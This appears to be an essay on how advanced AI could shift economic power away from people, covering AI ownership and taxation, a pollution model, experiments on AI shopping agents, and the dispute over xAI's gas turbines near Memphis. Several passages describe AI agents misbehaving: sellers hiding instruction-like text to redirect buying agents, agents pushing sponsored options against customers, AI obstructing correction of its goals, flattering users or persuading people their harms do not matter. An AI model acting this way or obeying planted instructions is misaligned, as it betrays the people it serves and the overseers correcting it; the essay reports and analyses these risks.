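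Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies as heavily as those two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

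They expect AI to weaken the tie between governments and people more than oil has. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people for them because oil runs out, whereas AI keeps improving. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, whom rulers with oil money still need. Companies and governments could then trade land, energy and robots among themselves for purposes of their own, such as holding territory or colonising Mars. Many parents might still want a human teacher, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

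Resource revenue alone does not determine how well a state looks after its people. In an example from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that some oil rulers build welfare states because they face a credible threat of revolt.

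Drago and Laine accept this explanation but expect surveillance and autonomous drones to remove the threat of revolt. Their argument therefore depends less on the comparison with oil than on a prediction about how easily governments with AI could suppress an uprising. The argument is weaker for democracies, since Norway's voters kept their power when the oil money came.

### If people own the machines

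*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, contains the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that people as a whole would keep their economic power even if wages end. AI systems need not own anything. If they are property, as tractors are, everything they earn goes to their human owners. Competition doesn't change this, because an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and keep the profit without ever checking on it.

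Even AI systems that earned wages might have little to spend. If a system costs $1,000 a year to run and can earn $50,000, making more copies is profitable until competition among them lowers the wage to about $1,000. Each copy would then spend everything it earns on its own computing. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax away more than half of them and give the money to people.

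The essay concludes that a small group of people would probably end up with most of the power. Its author guesses that such extreme concentration, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI systems that are technically aligned, meaning they do what people want.

Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the discussion below the essay. Their best point is that income from property depends on a state that protects property. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension. They also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader objected that such rules keep out poorer people and give machines no advantage. That is true, but keeping out poorer people supports the concern in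 the essay that a few people will own nearly everything.

The argument about copying is weaker. Some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference and stay ahead for a long time. An AI system might do the same. The essay's author conceded that wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close.

The end of wages would move spending from workers to owners, but it would not be enough to move spending from owners to machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) show how few owners there might be. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 in the United States for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.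 The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap homes don't contribute to making robots.

According to Trammell and Patel, the rich have until now limited their own share of income by saving. Tools needed people to use them, so each addition to capital earned less than the one before and made workers more valuable. Robots that can use the tools would remove this limit. Income would then go increasingly to whoever started out rich, saved most and earned the highest returns. Large investors tend to earn higher returns because they can buy into fast-growing private companies.

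### What a few owners would want

A few rich owners might care a great deal about the air they themselves breathe. With σ = 2 in Stokey's model, someone with a thousand times the income would pay a million times as much for the same small improvement. If one owner received the income of a thousand people, she would pay a thousand times what they had paid in total. With the elasticity of 0.6 from the surveys about nature, she would pay only about 6 per cent of their total. Nobody has measured how such large fortunes affect willingness to pay, so the answer could lie anywhere in this range.

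Both calculations assume that she can't avoid the smoke, but she can buy an estate upwind of the factory and filter the indoor air. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach and ignoring the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Such owners would have reason to keep factories away from the beach but not from Kansas City.

Money protects owners less well from climate change, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Having few owners could even help against these threats, because each would bear a larger share of the damage and have fewer people to bargain with. In the earlier example, preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide cost $50 and avoided $100 of harm worldwide. No small country would pay for that on its own, but an owner who would otherwise suffer $60 of the harm would.

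But much of the $100 of harm is illness and death among other people. When factories needed workers, a heatwave that made them ill also cost the owners money, but once machines do the work, people's illness will cost the owners nothing. If only $30 of the harm is damage to property, even someone who owns all the property in the world will not spend $50 to prevent the whole $100 of harm, unless she cares about the victims.

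Owners' demand should be strongest for preventing extinction, since they would die too. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that leaders might, at worst, sit out a ferocious conflict between AI systems in a bunker or as uploaded copies of their minds. An owner who expected to survive this way would have less reason to prevent the conflict.

People without jobs would have plenty of free time and no accidents at work, whatever the owners wanted, but few would enjoy that time without an income.

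### Taxes and shares in place of wages

Governments could restore ordinary people's spending by redistributing what the machines earn. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, work out when all national income would go to the owners of capital, and recommend a tax-funded basic income. Another proposal, which *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) attributes to Le Grand, is universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an ownership stake.

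A basic income leaves people more dependent on the government than owning shares does, because a government can end the income by ceasing to pay it but has to take shares away from the people who own them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes giving everyone some money from taxes on AI, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution gives the state economic power over people just as it stops needing their taxes. Owning shares reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because shareholders still need courts that will uphold their ownership.

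The money might also be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel argue that a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, because capital can leave any single country that taxes it. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can leave her existing capital where it is and put all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent, as it might in a fully automated economy.

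Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel put income from natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent of the total, so taxing it would not raise enough. A flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, but it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Lockwood that finds consumption taxes useful while AI is replacing workers, but warns that they may fail once it has replaced them all.

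Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax would then help. In Restrepo's model, the first can hold without the second, because the labour share vanishes while average wages stay above their old level. People could therefore keep buying things without a tax on capital, but they would have very little influence over what the economy made.

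Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. They also doubt that people can have real power only if production depends on them. People who could do great damage would have power too, though a society would need some ingenuity to build a safe constitution on that.

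### Giving less weight to the harm

Stokey's model can show how much pollution would rise if people's interests counted for less. The extension here is only an illustration, and no published paper makes it. Multiply the harm from pollution by a human weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the original model, so that the decision-maker maximises

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − w(B/γ)p^γ.

With σ = 2 and the same numbers as before (β = 3, γ = 2 and B = 1/3), pollution after cleaning has begun is

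p = A^(−2/7) × w^(−3/7).

If w falls from 1 to 1/100, pollution is 7.2 times as high at the same level of technology (A). Cleaning also starts later, when A reaches 4.6 instead of 1. Growth still brings pollution down from then on, but technology has to improve 1,000-fold to offset the increase. At 2 per cent a year, this takes about 350 years.

The 1,000-fold improvement in the model's technology could come sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think AI could plausibly bring explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. If technology in the model improved by 30 per cent a year, the improvement would take about 26 years.

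The figures depend on how expensive cleaning is. With β = 90, roughly Shapiro and Walker's estimate for American factories, pollution would start far lower. Cutting w to 1/100 would multiply pollution by about 10, but technology would have to improve only about 105-fold to offset the increase.

A weight of 1/100 is less extreme than it sounds. The regulator in the factory town compared the dollars people would pay for clean air with the dollars it would cost. This is the same as setting w = s^σ, where s is people's share of all spending. With σ = 2, w is 1/100 when people still do a tenth of all spending.

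The weight w could also keep falling as technology improves. If w shrinks as A^(−k), pollution varies as A^((3k−2)/7), so it rises with growth once k exceeds 2/3. With the regulator's method, pollution rises when people's spending grows less than half as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the air gets cleaner when people's spending grows by 6 per cent, but dirtier when it grows by 4 per cent, even though people are still getting richer. When w is 0, nobody cleans anything and pollution grows at the same rate as A.

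σ also depends on who decides. For a machine whose goal is to maximise output, the millionth unit is worth as much as the first, so σ is 0. Pollution then rises with growth even if the machine gives full weight to the harm. At A = 10, pollution is 2.5, compared with 0.52 when the woman in Stokey's model chooses for herself.

### Whom the AI systems serve

How much influence people keep depends on what the AI systems pursue and on whose behalf. In all the cases below, people have little power to bargain over wages, but their influence through purchases and through votes and law varies.

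| | Purchases | Votes and law |
|---|---|---|
| AI with its own resources | People's share shrinks | Only while the state still answers to people |
| AI with a proxy objective | Count only where they affect the target | Work if people can still change the target |
| Aligned AI serving few people | Mostly the owners' | Mostly the owners' |
| Aligned AI serving many people | Survive, with income from shares or taxes | Survive |

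*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a 2026 essay by Kulveit, criticises economists for assuming that only humans consume. If AI systems owned capital and had goals, their spending would steer production just as people's does. They would have little use for clean city air, since a filter on the building is enough to protect computers from dust.

People could still buy things with whatever they owned, but their share of wealth would probably shrink. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, whoever saves most ends up owning the world, and a machine that needs only electricity could save more than any person. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to hand over more and more power until AI systems control most real resources, even if each system is aligned with its user and developer. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive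 this for long.

The reply that machines need not own anything is strongest here, because a law could forbid them from owning things. But people might not keep such a law. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors said he expected the assumption about AI rights to break down first.

**AI with a proxy objective.** Even AI systems owned by people could pursue a proxy such as profit or GDP. O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to do this in a growth-based economy. They doubt that greater efficiency would save the environment, because a firm that learns to make something with less energy usually makes more of it.

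Law could still work in this case, because a pollution tax that kept rising with incomes would add the missing harm to the target. But a system that is good at raising profits may also be good at lobbying against the tax. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee that people can correct the target as they go holds only if the system does not obstruct them.

People might not want to correct it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case it can for the view it opposes by imagining people who prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that tell them the truth. To keep up with their rivals, these people use systems that give them a little of what they want and divert more than 99 per cent of the resources to the systems' own aims. The essay describes this story as more convincing than its author had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale.

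**Aligned AI serving few people.** If AI systems faithfully serve a small group of owners, the human weight could be close to 0 for smoke in a city where none of the owners live, but high for a pandemic that might kill them. Elections might continue, but a government that needed neither workers nor soldiers would have less reason to respect the results. Everyone else would have to rely on the owners' goodwill, which might be enough for cheap improvements, such as a filter that cost an owner a millionth of their income.

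**If aligned AI serves many people**, unpriced goods could do better than they ever did under markets and elections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Ignorance or poor organisation caused many of the failures in the historical cases, and such systems could help with both. An AI adviser could have warned the workers who cut artificial stone about the dust, and told house buyers what the local air would do to their children.

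AI could also make deals cheaper to negotiate. The town's 10,000 households would each pay $200 for clean air, but they won't reach an agreement with the factory if negotiating costs each of them $300 in time and legal fees. Kulveit accepts that AI may make such bargaining nearly free. If it cost $1 per household, the households would make the deal without waiting for an election.

An AI representative whose only task is to serve one household would still have a reason to claim that the household doesn't mind the smoke, so that the neighbours pay for clean air and the household gets it for nothing. The representatives could avoid this by agreeing to pay only if nearly everyone else does, and Trammell and Patel think that AI systems may be much better than people at making promises they can't break. Without such an agreement, the town would still need a law that binds everyone.

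The disagreement about this case is partly about what "aligned" means. In the discussion below the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit said that people could lose their influence even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and approved of. For example, a government's AI might serve the interests of the state as an institution, while elected politicians merely signed what it produced. The essay's author replied that politicians would foresee this and change the system's goals.

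Another worry is that AI may change what people want. Kulveit's essay compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what she wants. An AI system told to keep the townspeople satisfied could slow the factory down, at a cost of $100 million a year, or it could persuade them that the smoke doesn't bother them, which would probably cost much less.

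## AI agents that buy on people's behalf

Even people who keep their income may stop choosing what they buy with it. An AI shopping agent finds a product and buys it after its user types a sentence or two about what they want. If agents did most of the buying, people's spending would steer production only to the extent that the agents acted on what people wanted.

So far people have delegated very little of their shopping to AI agents. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, so the agents' share was about one dollar in 2,000. Stripe is only one company and the two figures come from different years, but even if this estimate were ten times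 too low, the share would be only one dollar in 200. Agent orders are growing fast, though. In *Agentic BFCM* (2026), Forter counted 197 times as many of them across its own network of merchants as in the 2025 peak season.

Many more people take advice from AI and then buy for themselves than let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle the transaction. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Advice can also steer demand, because shoppers who look only at the products an AI suggests won't buy any others.

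### From a want to an order

Suppose a father wants paint for his daughter's bedroom. He would pay extra for paint that gives off few harmful fumes, but he asks his agent only for "white paint for a child's bedroom, by Friday". The agent searches some shops that list each paint's price, colour and customer ratings. One maker gives its paint the vague label "family friendly". Another publishes a measurement of the fumes in a data sheet that the agent never opens. The agent orders a paint based on what it has found.

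The paint's fumes could be overlooked at any of these steps. The father didn't mention them, most shops don't list them, and the agent can't easily check the maker's claims. Customer ratings don't help much, because buyers can judge how well a paint covers the wall but not what it does to a child's lungs over ten years. *Shaping Sustainable Consumer Choices Through Agentic Commerce in the Grocery Retail Sector*, a University of Gothenburg study, likewise found that the interface affected what people shopping for groceries through ChatGPT could notice, correct or overlook.

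In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures both to people being unable to state everything they want and to agents misreading some of what people do state. Both problems get worse when people care about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, including the safety of the neighbourhood. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate simple choices more readily than complex ones.

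### What agents respond to

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choice. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a customer with no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

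They then gave each product a score U, made up of its position, its labels, its price, its ratings and reviews, and whatever else made that product attractive. The chance that the agent picks a product is

e^U for that product ÷ the sum of e^U over all eight.

The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10 per cent of the time. The last row is calculated from their price estimates.

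| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10 per cent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

A manufacturer that makes its product safer and has to charge 10 per cent more will lose sales unless agents give some weight to safety. A shop endorsement such as "Overall Pick" would more than make up for the loss, so a safety label might work well if agents gave it weight. But the researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" labels at random, and the agents favoured the labelled products anyway. The researchers did not test any safety or environmental label.

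A product's position also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped it about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A software update can therefore shift demand between producers even when customers' preferences haven't changed.

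The agents did much better when the customer stated a want and the page showed which products met it. The newest models almost never made a mistake when told to stay within a budget or buy a certain colour or brand. So if the father had asked for low fumes and the shop had listed fume levels, an agent would probably have found the right paint.

Later experiments suggest that some of these biases shrink when models reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people do, and position affected their final choice mainly when the models were set to do little reasoning. But the MIT Media Lab found agents far more susceptible than people to short persuasive messages and to changes in order, price and ratings. Harvard Business Review (2026) describes tests of eight sales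 tactics on four models, in which only product ratings consistently worked on agents as they do on people.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much sellers' wording is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six different additions each won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. One of the most valuable additions was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against a rival whose description gave the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They ran the full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer agents may be harder to sway. For an agent like GPT-4o, though, a well-chosen sentence could be worth more to a seller than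 a real improvement that is hard to describe.

### Concerns that the customer doesn't mention

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents avoid harm to animals when the user hasn't mentioned it. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to book outings for travellers. One traveller wants an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the agent can book a bullfight, a flamenco show or several other things. Across 13 such requests, an agent choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 19 per cent.

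These figures may make the agents look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request. A human travel agent might also have booked the bullfight, but there are no human results to compare with the agents' results.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers gave the same models new standing instructions from a fictional travel company that favours outings good for people, animals and places. The share of harmless bookings rose by 48 percentage points on average, and reached 94 per cent for Opus 4.8. Some of the increase may reflect general obedience to instructions. But the models could clearly tell which outings did harm, and most acted on that knowledge only when someone raised the subject. Here the company raised it, and the traveller didn't mention it.

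The agents avoided some harms without being told to. They turned down a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. They were more likely to avoid an activity if animal welfare made up a larger share of what people write and search for about it. This is weak evidence because it covers only 13 requests, but it suggests that when a customer doesn't mention safety, agents might avoid well-known dangers and miss obscure ones.

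A test of product safety supports the same conclusion. In *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hid a danger in each of 48 shopping questions, such as a metal container that might be used in a microwave. GPT-4o handled the danger properly in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 37 per cent, GPT-5.2 in 35 per cent and human experts in 77 per cent. The researchers had removed questions that most models answered correctly, so the scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary purchases. The large gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is also some reason to expect models released since to do better.

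An agent that overlooks how a product was made may be no worse than the shopper it replaces, because people often ignore such attributes too. In two experiments with 529 participants, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that when people were simply told a product was sustainable, they chose it no more often than chance. Describing its good consequences, or saying that other people chose it, roughly doubled the odds that participants picked it.

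### When sellers use agents too

Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth its full value to the customer if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025.

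When each buying agent received the three best matches from the market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who always chose the cheapest suitable menu without knowing about the other features. The agents learned about those features by asking the businesses.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. This does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait can't compare the first offer with later ones. In a market like this, a contractor who spends an extra minute working out how to do a job safely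 could lose it to one who answers at once.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards or hiding text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while GPT-4o often sent every payment to the cheats. Sellers can also gain without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases this made no clear difference, but in the rest it raised the product's share of sales, once by almost 24 percentage points.

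Better models will not solve the problem if the agent works for someone other than the buyer. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study by Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models booked flights while the platform's interests conflicted with the customer's. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. An agent can also steer people through its choice of questions, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. If the agent asks the father about colour and never about fumes, it has already narrowed what he will buy.

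### Wants that are too costly to act on now

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could act on more of people's preferences when shopping than people do themselves. Suppose low-fume paint costs $4 more than ordinary paint and a father would pay up to $10 more for it, but he would have to spend an hour reading data sheets to find it, and he values that hour at $20. He buys ordinary paint, and its maker never learns that he wanted anything else. If an agent can read the data sheets for a few cents, he buys the low-fume paint. Once thousands of parents do the same, paint makers have a reason to reduce the fumes.

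The effort of finding and comparing sustainable products seems to be a common obstacle to buying them. *LLMGreenRec* (2026) cites a survey in which 54 per cent of Vietnamese consumers said they would pay up to 10 per cent more for products made from recycled or sustainable materials. It argues that well-meaning shoppers go back to familiar products because this search is so tiring.

Agents could also bargain where people wouldn't bother, because they cost little to run. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027, and talks to many owners at once. An agent might also discover wants that its user has never put into words. If a house buyer keeps liking homes with large windows near parks, the agent can ask whether she cares about daylight and green space. People who dislike shopping would gain some free time, which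 is an unpriced good.

The experiments support part of this case. Agents search widely, ask about features that a menu leaves out and penalise products labelled "Sponsored". But Shahidi and colleagues also expect capable agents to resist sellers' tricks, and the evidence for that is mixed. They contrast agents that customers bring with agents that shops provide, which know the shop's stock better but may steer customers towards what suits the shop. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents, so its customers can't yet bring their own.

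### Why good purchases don't clean a city's air

Low-fume paint protects the family that buys it, but everyone in a city breathes its cleaner air, whoever pays for it. Suppose that in a city of a million people, delivering a parcel by electric van instead of diesel costs $1 more and prevents $3 of harm from exhaust fumes. The city would gain $2 overall, but the customer's own share of the $3 is three ten-thousandths of a cent, so an agent that serves only her interests will choose diesel. A million such agents would leave the city with dirty air that nobody wanted, even if each one searched perfectly and understood its user completely.

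Better agents could even make the air slightly worse. Some people now pay the extra dollar out of goodwill, and they might stop if they told an agent to find the best deal and never saw the choice.

The travel experiment suggests one way around this. A bullfight harms the bull rather than the traveller, much as exhaust fumes mostly harm people other than the customer. Yet changing the company's standing instructions raised the share of harmless bookings by almost 50 percentage points. A retailer could likewise tell its agents to prefer electric vans, which would affect thousands of orders at once. But it would have to charge $1 more per parcel than a rival, whose customers would get the same cleaner air without paying for it.

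These experiments could not have shown whether agents improve city air, because each judged an agent by what it chose for one customer at a time. Regulation caused most of the fall in pollution from American factories, and shoppers had little to do with it. A strict limit on exhaust fumes would remove the diesel van from every agent's options, even when the user had never thought about air quality.

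## Data centres and the neighbours who object to them

A limit on exhaust fumes helps people only if they can get a government to impose and enforce it. Disputes over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, now test whether they can. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and neighbours complain about noise, dirty air, water use and rising power bills. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so the neighbours can't bargain through wages as the roofers did. They have to rely on votes, courts and local land-use rules.

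### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs its chatbot Grok from data centres called Colossus around Memphis, Tennessee. The first opened in 2024 near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. The grid could not supply enough power quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines to generate electricity. According to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, more than 30 turbines ran there for over a year before xAI received a permit in July 2025. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit. The timeline *Primary documents* records that the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot.

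That July, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install turbines in Southaven, just across the state line, to power a second data centre in Memphis. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines would need no air permit, because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months.

The first three gas turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. By early January there were 27, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in April 2026. The number kept growing after the NAACP sued. Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines* reported 46 in May, and Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reported 69 by the end of July. Mississippi Today also found that xAI had added turbines without telling the regulator beforehand, though the regulator said xAI didn't have to give notice.

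The NAACP says that one of its members, a nurse who rents a house less than a mile from the plant, sleeps in earplugs because of it, and that a member couple whose home has been in the family for more than 20 years have talked about leaving.

### How much the turbines pollute

There are few measurements of the pollution. Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit* reports that nobody was officially tracking emissions from the temporary turbines because they had no permit. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides from a larger fleet. These figures come from the side that is suing, and they are for what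 the turbines could emit, which may be more than they did emit.

Memphis has some air quality measurements, but they conflict. In June 2025 the city had the air tested for ten pollutants and found no dangerous levels, though the tests covered only two days and left out ozone. In August, Time magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data centre were 79 per cent higher than before xAI arrived. Both results could be right, because a short test can miss bad days and peak levels are a poor guide to the average.

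In March 2026 a state board approved a permanent plant in Southaven with 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. The draft permit capped the turbines' nitrogen oxides at 423 tons a year, according to AI Directory, which is about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's estimate for the first 27 turbines, which could generate 495 megawatts, comes to 3.4 tons per megawatt, roughly ten times as much.

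Some of that gap may come from how each side calculates, but most of it is plausible. Only 14 of the 27 had selective catalytic reduction, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water before they leave the chimney. The rest relied on injecting water into the flame, which is less effective. This is another example of the technique effect, because the same company can make the same electricity with far less pollution and does so where it needs a permit.

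The permitted plant will still be a large polluter. xAI's application gives a figure of more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, and 6 million tons of greenhouse gases, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The regulator's air permit manager said modelling showed that emissions would stay within federal and state standards, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. The NAACP and its lawyers said the permit failed to show this, and that the state should have made xAI pay for reductions at other polluters nearby because ozone in the area already exceeds the federal limit.

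### The permit board and the courts

Hundreds of people came to a public hearing in February 2026 to denounce the plant. Floodlight reports that no resident spoke in favour of it when the board met in March. The seven-member board approved it unanimously. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld its decision in November after two days of evidence on the appeal.

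The neighbours have done better in federal court. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter that lacks a required permit. Under the rules Mississippi has adopted, anyone building a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant must first get a permit, and must use the best available controls. xAI replied that its turbines were mobile and so exempt. In April, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) argued in xAI's favour that the turbines were only temporary, for use until permanent power arrived.

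On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected the exemption and allowed the case to go ahead. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she accepted that the state had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. The state's advice is some defence for xAI, which had asked for it. But the NAACP quotes an EPA statement, issued with its new turbine rule, that the agency had never treated even portable turbines as mobile engines. And in July the state let 13 of the "temporary" turbines stay beyond 12 months, three of them by up to five months.

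The ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law. If xAI did, it could be fined up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost up to about $45 million, which a company investing $20 billion could treat as a fee for starting early. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines could reach about $1.2 billion a year, and waiting for permits might have been cheaper.

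In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer supported the request (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). Part of the argument was that the armed forces use Grok. Judge Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Within a week the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

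Meanwhile the turbines kept running. The court postponed an August hearing on whether to shut them down before trial, and the state's schedule allows the last ones to stay until July 2027. Residents have also sued over the noise, in a case reported to affect more than 10,000 people (720 The Voice, *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise*, 2026). The companies want a judge to dismiss several of the claims. In early November, Harress reported that Musk had announced two more data centres at the site (*Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, 2026).

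### Opposition in the rest of the country

Southaven's neighbours lost before a state board, but local opponents elsewhere have often won. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of projects that opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes delayed projects that may still be built.

Opponents most often seek a moratorium, a temporary ban on new permits. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved towards one (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, counted eight new moratoriums in a single week of September, as well as Kentucky's first permanent county ban. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. It covers data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more and can last up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s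 Data Center Moratorium*). Few other states have followed. Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, found that state bills were struggling while efforts by towns and councils were succeeding.

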